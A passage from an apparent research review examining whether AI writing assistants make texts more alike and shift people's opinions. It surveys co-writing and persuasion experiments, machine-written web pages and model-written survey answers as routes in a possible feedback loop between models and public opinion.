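Abdulhai and colleagues stress that even minimal edits changed the meaning, but their prompt for "minimal" edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Their prompt to revise for grammar had a much smaller effect. Without the expert's comments, gpt-5-mini moved the essays by 0.051 on the embedding scale under the grammar prompt and by 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt. Gemini-2.5-flash moved them by 0.039 and 0.347.

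A language model can shift essays in a shared direction without making them more alike. If it moved every essay the same distance in the same direction, they would be as far apart as before. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revised essays were also less diverse, but they present fuller evidence for the shared direction.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured convergence in style directly. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured the variance of the scores across texts. With two common instructions, to rephrase or to fix syntax and grammar, the variance fell by 16% to 51% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source. In the twelfth,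 where Llama 3 fixed the grammar of abstracts, it rose by 23%.

The polished texts kept most of their content. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, 87% scored above 0.95 against the original. The models seemed to preserve meaning better here than in the self-driving car essays, perhaps because polishing a text is a smaller job than revising it in response to an expert's criticism. But this kind of score can also miss a small change that matters, such as the swap of "benefits" and "drawbacks".

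Whether texts converge can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college under three prompts. These asked it to improve the essay, to strengthen the argument and include counterarguments, or to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored the essays on six structural features. The essays became far more alike in how they linked their points, with variance falling by 70% to 78%, but differed more in how many perspectives they included. The depth of their arguments also varied more when the prompt was specific. No students took part in the rewriting, and one OpenAI model scored another's work, so the result is better evidence about prompts than about how students write with AI.

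### Published writing

Sourati and colleagues also looked for convergence in published texts. They calculated the monthly variance in writing complexity from 2018 for about 80,000 computer science abstracts, 318,000 Reddit stories and 380,000 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites. The Patch data end in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and the other two sets end a year later.

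After the release, the variance in all three either fell faster or began to fall after having risen. The variance of the abstracts was already falling, and it began to fall almost three times as fast. Only the Patch articles showed a sudden drop at the release itself, and the later change in their trend was barely significant (p = 0.049).

The researchers then used a Granger test to check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another that already use its own past values. The share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped to predict later variance for the abstracts, with a lag of five months, and for the Reddit stories, with a lag of 20 months. It didn't for the Patch articles. The Reddit result is shaky, because the data cover only two years after ChatGPT's release and the test estimated almost as many quantities as it had observations left over. These predictive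 relationships also don't show that AI caused the decline.

A study of a single conference over a longer period found a different pattern. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers they could obtain from the main conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026, and compared those from 2021 to 2023 with those from 2024 to 2026, the first that could have been written with widely available AI tools. Words became longer and the text harder to read, but the vocabulary within each paper became about 19% more varied, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. The move to longer words began around 2021 or 2022, so AI tools did not start it, though they may have accelerated it.

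Kosch and colleagues conclude that the prose did not homogenize. However, varied vocabulary within each paper doesn't rule out convergence between papers, since everyone could be using the same wide range of words. They tested convergence directly only once, by measuring the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper, using samples of 25 papers per year. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before the tools were available and ended when their use was probably most widespread, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which more AI use produces more shared phrasing.

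This measure is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the analysis left the publisher's copyright notice in the text, and the notice's changing frequency produced a false trend.

The papers acquired a recognisable common style. A classifier using only words such as "of", "this" and "were" could tell papers of 2021 to 2023 from those of 2024 to 2026 with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same test around 2014 scored 0.58. As with the revised essays, the texts seem to have changed in the same direction without necessarily becoming more alike. The conference also almost tripled in size between 2022 and 2026 and attracted new authors, and the researchers did not follow individual authors over time.

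In peer review, writing with a model can affect a decision. Abdulhai and colleagues studied the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference that forbids reviewers from generating reviews with AI. A detector classed 21% of its roughly 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by a model, and had GPT-4o pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. These are the shares of reviews that mentioned some of them:

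| Point in the review | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

The AI reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews on a scale from 0 to 10. That is a difference of 0.3 points, although the abstract reports "a full point". Both reviews in a pair judged the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, but it might arise because reviewers who break the rules to save time may also be more lenient. The comparison shows a change in what reviewers look for, but doesn't measure whether the AI reviews resemble one another more than the human ones do.

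### One assistant or two

In most of these experiments, each person worked with one general-purpose assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a second would preserve more variety. Each participant wrote a short argumentative essay and a short creative one, in about five minutes each. One group had no AI, one had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and one had both models in different roles. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants gave feedback in messages of at most 50 words, so they influenced the essays mostly through suggestions.

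To compare the essays' content, the researchers had another model extract three to five key points from each essay, then calculated how similar the points were across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), while two assistants made almost no difference. Both groups with AI wrote better essays than the group without, by about 0.3 and 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between one assistant and two was not significant.

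The evidence that two assistants are better than one is limited. A direct comparison gave p = 0.065, short of the usual threshold of 0.05, and the increase that the second assistant seemed to prevent was only 0.013. The study used 247 of the 419 people recruited, because the rest failed an attention check or wrote too little, and the researchers suspect that many of those excluded were bots. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often. Because the second assistant had both a different model and a special role, the experiment can't show which of these helped.

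### What causes the convergence?

In their research review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) list several possible reasons why writing with language models may make texts more alike. They say that training models to predict the next word favours common continuations over rare ones. Training on human feedback reduces variety further, and millions of people use the same few models.

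Next-word prediction alone seems unlikely to make texts more alike, since a well-trained base model should produce rare phrasings about as often as people do. Padmakumar and He's experiment fits this. Essays written with GPT-3 did not become significantly more alike, even though the writers all used the same model, while the model trained on feedback did reduce diversity. This is the best evidence that sharpened output matters more than sharing a model, although one non-significant result can't rule out a small effect of sharing.

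The two causes probably work together. A sharpened model gives most users the same suggestion instead of the different ones that a more varied model can give. In a 2024 experiment on generating ideas, Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model proposed similar ones to different people.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. In the self-driving car essays, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pushed the text in the same direction, so they share some tendencies. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that giving models explicitly different roles might preserve variety, but testing this would require assigning the roles to two copies of the same model.

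The evidence that assistants tend towards balance comes mostly from the rise in neutral essays about money and happiness. Earlier measurements of hedging answers to survey questions make this explanation plausible, but Abdulhai and colleagues did not test it, for example by telling the assistant to argue for the writer's side. The models were also not always balanced. They leaned towards support for self-driving cars, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the lean of edited posts varied by topic. Sharpening would make a model's default position on a topic more uniform across users, and on some topics that default is neutral.

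### From short tasks to current use

None of these studies used the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Padmakumar and He used models from the early 2020s, the trial of 100 people used a small model from 2024, and Kumar and colleagues, who used the newest models, found the smallest effect on content. The assistants in that last study only gave brief feedback, so its result doesn't show that newer models cause less convergence. How people use a model seems to matter at least as much as which model they use, and the studies of light use mostly find small effects or none.

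The experiments also differ from ordinary writing because participants wrote for between five minutes and about an hour on assigned topics, and many did it for pay. Someone writing to a friend or a local newspaper has more reason to sound like herself. But the conference reviewers also had professional reasons to take care, and many still submitted AI-generated reviews.

People and models also keep adapting to each other, which no single session can show. In the conference papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 by 2026, while "underscore" continued to rise. Authors may have learned to avoid words that readers associate with AI, or newer models may use them less. A study of vocabulary in 2024 would therefore be a poor guide to vocabulary in 2026.

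Another change could mean that the early findings understate the effect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of this research assumes a person writes and an AI helps, whereas in some newer uses the AI carries out most of the process and the person steps in at certain stages. In the experiments, the heavy users came closest to this, and their essays changed most. They chose how much to use the AI, which weakens the trial as evidence of cause. That matters less here, because people outside the laboratory also decide for themselves how much to delegate, and the texts that reach readers and training sets reflect those decisions.

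### Similar texts and similar views

Texts can become more alike while people's views stay the same. Suppose 60% of writers support a proposal, 40% oppose it, and half of each side hand their essays to an assistant that always writes a balanced one. The published essays would then be 30% for, 20% against and 50% neutral. A developer who fitted the next model to those essays would wrongly conclude that half the public was neutral.

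Style can mislead in the same way. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess people's traits from texts those people had written themselves, then applied the classifiers to versions a model had polished. The classifiers became less accurate, and they mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse. A reader or program that inferred political leanings from polished text could therefore see a shift to the left that had not happened.

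People might also come to agree on a proposal but defend it in very different words and for different reasons, and a measure of shared phrases or vocabulary would not detect that their views had converged. Embedding scores can miss disagreement, since two essays that discuss the same arguments in the same order can score as similar even if one is for the proposal and the other against.

A calibrated assistant could match public opinion overall while misrepresenting individual users. If 60% of users were in favour and 40% against, and the assistant wrote essays in those proportions without regard to what each user thought, the essays would match public opinion, but 48% of them would argue against their own author's view (0.6 × 0.4 for supporters who receive an opposing essay, plus 0.4 × 0.6 for opponents who receive a supporting one). Some of those authors would rewrite the essay, and some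 would submit it anyway, as the heavy users did with essays they felt were not in their own voice. We could learn whether any of them came to believe what the essay said only by asking them.

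## Does using a language model change what people believe?

Using a language model can change the opinions people report, at least for a while, if the model favours one side. Researchers have shown this for writing assistants with a built-in slant and for chatbots instructed to persuade. There is less evidence on ordinary use, and nobody seems to have tested a model that presents each view in proportion to how many people hold it.

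The opinions people report can also change when their beliefs don't. Someone who has just argued in writing that social media does more good than harm may repeat that in a survey to avoid contradicting herself, then report her old view again a few days later. A shift is better evidence of a changed belief if it lasts for weeks or months, or if it affects what people do.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

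Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions that steered it towards arguing that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested how to continue, and the writer could accept the suggestion word by word.

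The researchers measured people's writing and opinions separately. Independent judges rated each sentence, and by their ratings, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistants moved the writing by about 0.5 standard deviations and the survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19, less than half as much.

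Haste explains some of the effect on the text. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted the opinions in posts by 0.38 for people who finished within 160 seconds and by 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. But most participants did not simply accept whatever the model suggested, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help.

The experiment shows what a strongly slanted assistant can do, since 86% of its complete sentences argued for the chosen side. It can't show whether the change lasted, because participants took the survey in the same session. Jakesch and colleagues also didn't measure participants' opinions before the task. They asked them at the end what they had thought beforehand, and found that the assistant had affected those recollections too.

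Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed some of these problems in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help. People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

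The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its suggestions. These people probably differed from the rest to begin with, but that difference would tend to hide a shift towards the assistant, because in the earlier experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its position, while the control group did not move. The researchers again measured only short-term effects.

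Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily when they take the survey. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Do warnings help?

Most participants didn't notice the slant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment they told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

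Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their view. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot running on gpt-5.6-terra that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and found that disclosing its persuasive intent reduced its effect. But merely labelling a message as AI-generated seems to do little.

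People may be able to resist an argument once they know someone wants to convince them, but find it harder to resist a phrase that appears in the middle of their own sentence. That would reconcile these results, but no experiment has compared the two directly. With a calibrated model, there would also be no persuasive intent to disclose, and a notice that "this assistant gives each opinion as often as the public does" would be a different kind of warning from those in the experiments.

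### Conversations designed to persuade

Two large studies of persuasive chatbots appeared in December 2025. Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a rating scale.

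The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), covered nearly 77,000 British participants and more than 700 political topics, according to the Spokesman-Review. Hackenburg and his co-authors found that instructing a model to provide information made it more persuasive than other strategies did. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* adds that the chatbots that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims. Post-training could also make models more persuasive, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes the researchers' concern that even people with little computing power could use such techniques.

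The most detailed evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, who ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each person rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with either a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. This is how far each persuader moved people compared with the control group:

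| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

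The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

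In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a stranger. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two other survey experiments in which chatbots were as persuasive as traditional campaigning and cheaper, at $48 to $75 per voter compared with $100. But the traditional methods could still reach more people.

### How much of the effect lasts

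When Lin and colleagues contacted their participants again some weeks later, about a third of the shift remained, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from the first three experiments to rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people did. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but return rates were similar for the AI and human conditions.

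About one-seventh of the AI's effect lasted. The researchers argue that an effect this durable is hard to explain as people telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear. That is fair for the part that lasted, but the rest may have been real changes of mind that wore off, or may never have been changes of mind, and the data can't separate the two.

In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 and chose again, neither effect was detectable.

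*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), another study from the same group, compared effects on attitudes and on behaviour, such as signing a petition, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Instructing a model to give information made it better at changing attitudes but not at changing behaviour. If people signed petitions because their beliefs had changed, one would expect the combinations that changed attitudes more to change behaviour more too.

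These numbers also give a rough estimate of λ, the weight of the model's answers in people's expressed opinions. If participants started at 50 on average and the AI argued for 100, a shift of 12.9 points would cover about 26% of the distance, so λ would be about 0.26 just after the conversation. The 1.9 points that remained months later would give about 0.04. The theoretical illustrations used λ = 0.3, which is close to the first estimate, while the simulations on the Pokec network assumed about 0.9, which is far above both.

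A λ of 0.04 is for a single conversation, and people may consult a chatbot about the same issue many times. If the lasting effects simply added up, twelve conversations would cover more than a third of the distance. Hackenburg and colleagues call this an open question, since no experiment has measured whether the effects accumulate. However, these models were set up to be as persuasive as possible, and ordinary assistants aren't.

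### Towards the model or towards the evidence?

A person who changes her mind because a chatbot gave her true and relevant information has learned something. It would be odd to call that harm or to want to prevent it. That reasoning doesn't apply if she changes her mind simply because the chatbot expressed the opinion or generated a lot of text in favour of it.

People sometimes change their judgement to match an AI system's, even when the system gives no reasons. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's verdict without any reasons and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. People may have little at stake in judging faces, so the rate for political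 opinions could be much lower.

In political conversations, chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive effect when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts and evidence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their conversations, accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. People also felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate claims, and whether they thought the chatbot had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had. So people in these experiments seem to have moved towards whatever the model presented as evidence, whether or not it was true.

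The co-writing experiments point to something beyond information, since suggestions during writing had more effect than the same side's arguments in a list.

These causes are hard to separate because the person helps to produce the conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment shows the effect of being assigned to a conversation, but not the effect of what was said in it. Two people assigned to the same chatbot may have very different exchanges, for reasons that also affect their opinions afterwards. The evidence linking claims to persuasion has this weakness. The researchers did randomise the limit on the length and speed of the AI's replies, but that limit changed several things at once.

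### Ordinary use

Most political conversations with chatbots are requests for information or for help with writing and processing documents, rather than debates. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified what users were trying to do when political subjects came up, and found that these requests made up 89.5% of their messages. Someone asking how to appeal a tax decision, for example, is unlikely to change her politics as a result. If ordinary use does change opinions, it probably does so through the information people look up and the text they draft.

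Experiments suggest that looking up facts with a chatbot can change people's opinions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people read summaries that popular chatbots wrote in reply to simple questions about historical events. The summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had instructed the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) notes that this happened even when the information was accurate. A summary has to leave out most of the facts, and the ones it includes can favour one side even if they are all correct.

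*DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how 4,088 conversations with language models changed people's views on 65 policy questions. It compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, where a sample of the public answers the same questions before and after studying and discussing an issue. Deliberative polls are a sensible benchmark for separating learning from mere influence because they show roughly how opinion moves when people hear the arguments from one another. The participants' views changed because they had discussed the particular issue with a model, not merely because they had thought about it or used a chatbot.

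The models also did not differ significantly overall in their effect on people's views on any of the 12 discussion topics. This could be because people were responding to the evidence on each question, which is the same whichever model presents it, or because the models shared a slant. In the essay experiments, models from three companies did push the text in the same direction.

People who feel informed by a chatbot may also have been persuaded by it, and they find it hard to tell the difference. Users of the voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) mostly agreed that they had gained a better understanding of politics, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale. But in the study of political actions, the more people said they had learned from a combination of model and conversation type, the more it tended to change their attitudes (a correlation of 0.87).

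Users also influence the model during a conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) started a model with a fixed stance and measured both its opinion and the user's after several turns. In about 15% of cases the two opinions did not converge. When they do, some of the change may be in the model's opinion, so the gap between a user and her assistant can shrink without her changing her mind. An assistant that comes to agree with its user would also expose her to less disagreement than its first answer suggests.

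All of these studies are short. Logs of real conversations can cover months, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they are more realistic than experiments but aren't designed to show cause and effect. Heavy chatbot users may differ from other people in ways that also affect their politics. No published study seems to have followed ordinary users for months in a way that could isolate the model's influence. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment, which has no results yet, on the premise that nobody has adequately tested the question in its title.

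### What polls do to opinion

In the persuasion experiments, each participant used a model that argued for one side. The results show how far such a model can shift people's opinions, but a calibrated model argues for one side with some users and for the other side with the rest. No published experiment seems to have measured whether using a calibrated model shifts opinion on balance.

The closest available evidence comes from research on published opinion polls, which also show a population its own opinions. Researchers have looked for both bandwagon and underdog effects for decades, but Roy, Singh and Fournier still called the effect of polls on voting uncertain in *The Power of Polls?* (2021).

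There is better evidence for bandwagon effects. Araújo and Gatto (2022) studied the 2018 Brazilian elections, in which technical problems made some people vote after the first results had come out. They found a sizeable bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. In one online voting experiment, showing people polls increased the votes for the most popular option by 7% on average and reduced the votes for both small and middling options. Besco (2016) found in a survey experiment that American partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often talked about their vote with others.

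*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, attributes joining the leader to using its popularity as a mental shortcut, and joining the trailing side to a sense of fairness. Both effects can occur in the same population at once, and *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) notes that they can cancel out in the total, making polls look less influential than they are. That study surveyed 1,001 people in two panels, each questioned twice, and found both effects. People underestimated a poll's influence on them when it had weakened their earlier view, but not when it had strengthened it.

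A poll reports what share of the public holds each view without giving reasons, whereas a user who asks a calibrated model once gets reasons but doesn't learn the shares. She can't join a bandwagon unless she knows which side is ahead. If 60% of the public says yes, 40% of users will hear a no, and some of them might mistake it for the majority view and adopt it. The effects of polls therefore give some idea of what would happen if users learned the shares, for example from many answers or from one another, but not of how the arguments themselves would affect them.

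### Why the average can stay still

Suppose 1,000 people use a calibrated model to discuss a proposal that 600 of them support and 400 oppose. Each has one conversation, in which the model argues for the proposal with probability 0.6. On average, 240 supporters hear the case against it (0.4 × 600), and 240 opponents hear the case for it (0.6 × 400). If one in ten people in each of these groups switches sides, 24 supporters become opponents and 24 opponents become supporters. The proposal still has 600 supporters, although 48 people have changed their minds. Polls of overall support before and after would show no change, so detecting the switches would require surveying the same people both times.

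The two groups are the same size for any split, because the larger side has more people who could change their minds, but each person on the smaller side is more likely to hear the opposing view. The same balance kept the expected share constant when people copied the model's answer. Here it holds even if only a few people are persuaded, as long as both sides are equally easy to persuade.

People can also move further in the direction they already lean. If a calibrated model argued for a claim in 60% of conversations and against it in 40%, and each conversation moved people 5 points towards the side the model took, wherever they started, average agreement would rise by 1 point (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5). The model would then push the public towards the majority. If each conversation instead moved people a tenth of the way to the end of the scale that the model argued for, someone at 80 out of 100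 would go to 82 or 72, and a public with an average of 60 would stay at 60.

The limited evidence favours the second pattern. In Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with low agreement and 3.7 points among those who started with high agreement, though people near the top of a scale have less room to rise. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested GPT-4 in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people and found the effect its title describes. If hearing their own side has little effect on people, most changes in opinion come from people who hear the other side, and those changes can cancel out.

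Switches in the two directions don't cancel out if one side holds its views more firmly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that moderate people who are open to argument are easier to convince, while people with more extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. Suppose one in ten supporters who hear the other side switches, but only one in twenty opponents does. After one round, out of 1,000 people, 24 have left the supporting side and 12 have joined it, so support falls from 60% to 58.8%. The developer refits the model to 58.8%, and the same thing happens again. If the changes last, the opponents become the majority after nine rounds, even though the model matched public opinion at the start of each round. If only 14% of the switches lasted, which is the share of the AI's effect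 that survived in the long follow-up, it would take nearly 60 rounds.

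## Is there evidence that the whole loop is running?

In the full loop, models learn opinions from people, people's opinions move towards the models' answers, and later models learn from the people whose opinions have moved. There is good evidence that models pick up opinions from the text and ratings people produce. Experiments show that people's reported opinions move towards a model that argues for one side, though most of that movement fades within months. The last step has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have followed a shift in opinion from one model through its users into the next model.

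No major developer appears to calibrate its assistant to a poll, so any loop running today goes through ordinary training data. People's changed views could reach a new model through their conversations with the old one or through what they write on the web. If a developer did calibrate to polls, those views could also reach the model through survey answers.

### Training on conversations

Some developers train on what users type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 28 documents, including privacy policies and help pages, from six chatbot developers. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would switch to training on users' chats unless they opted out. Amazon's written policies don't mention training on chats, but a notice in its Nova assistant says the company may keep users' interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models".

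Permission to train on chats is not evidence that chats change a model's opinions. A company could use them mainly to improve coding and leave out anything political. The chats may also contain few opinions, since most political messages ask for information or for help with a document. Users' ratings could matter more, because training on the answers people prefer can strengthen the majority's view, as in the earlier example where people chose between two answers.

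### Machine-written pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that 24% of the pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

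AI detectors make mistakes, so the researchers used two and estimated how often each was wrong. They estimated the rate of false alarms partly by using pages from before 2022, because language models had written almost none of those pages.

In Hardt's equation for repeated retraining, λ is the fraction of training text that a model wrote. If a developer drew pages at random, and models had written every flagged page in full, λ would be about 0.24. Each retraining would then remove about three-quarters of the gap between the model and the stable distribution, so an error in one version would mostly be gone two versions later. The real λ is probably lower, because the 24% includes pages that a model only edited, and because developers filter their data. But the other 76% of pages count as fresh data only if their authors haven't picked up the model's views.

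Most of the growth is also on sites unlikely to contain much political argument. The least connected parts of the web, which include a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor, hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase. On the most connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, the share is 11.6%. News is more relevant to public opinion. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets. None of these figures measures which opinions the machine-written pages express.

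### Words that people borrow

The clearest evidence that people pick up a model's habits comes from unscripted speech, where a speaker can't paste in an answer. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since revised), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using a classifier to keep only spontaneous conversation. To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they compared each word ChatGPT uses unusually often with a blend of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

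Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It appeared in about 30% more education and business episodes and in slightly fewer sports episodes. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible margin.

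An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots cause such changes. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. The experiment shows that people keep using the chatbot's words for minutes, but not whether they do so for months.

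The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, however, and then fell below the level the comparison predicted, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in a sample covering all subjects. The fall came as OpenAI released a newer model for free and as more people came to see the word as a sign of AI writing. GPT-5, released in 2025, is also much less likely to use "delve" than earlier models were. If it had simply learned the word from people who had picked it up from those models, it should have kept using it often. Political opinions may behave differently, since a borrowed argument is harder to notice than an odd word.

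### Survey answers written by a model

A developer who calibrates a model to polls relies on people having answered them. Suppose 60% of the public says yes, but a tenth of the answers in a poll come from a model that says yes 90% of the time. The poll will show 63% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90), and the developer will calibrate the next model to 63%, although nobody has changed their mind. If a third of the answers came from the model, the poll would show 70%.

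Answers from a calibrated model would cause a different error. If the model answered yes 60% of the time and real support then fell to 50%, a poll in which the model supplied a third of the answers would show about 53%. The poll would understate the change, and so would the next model calibrated to it.

How often this happens depends on what one counts. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use a model to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a survey company's panel with no human involved.

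Many participants in online studies use a language model to help them answer. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports that over a third of respondents on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using one to write open-ended answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a lab that found signs of model use in up to 45% of submissions, including one that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". These rates probably overstate the damage to a calibration target, because people seem to use models mostly for open-ended or difficult questions, but calibration relies on multiple-choice ones.

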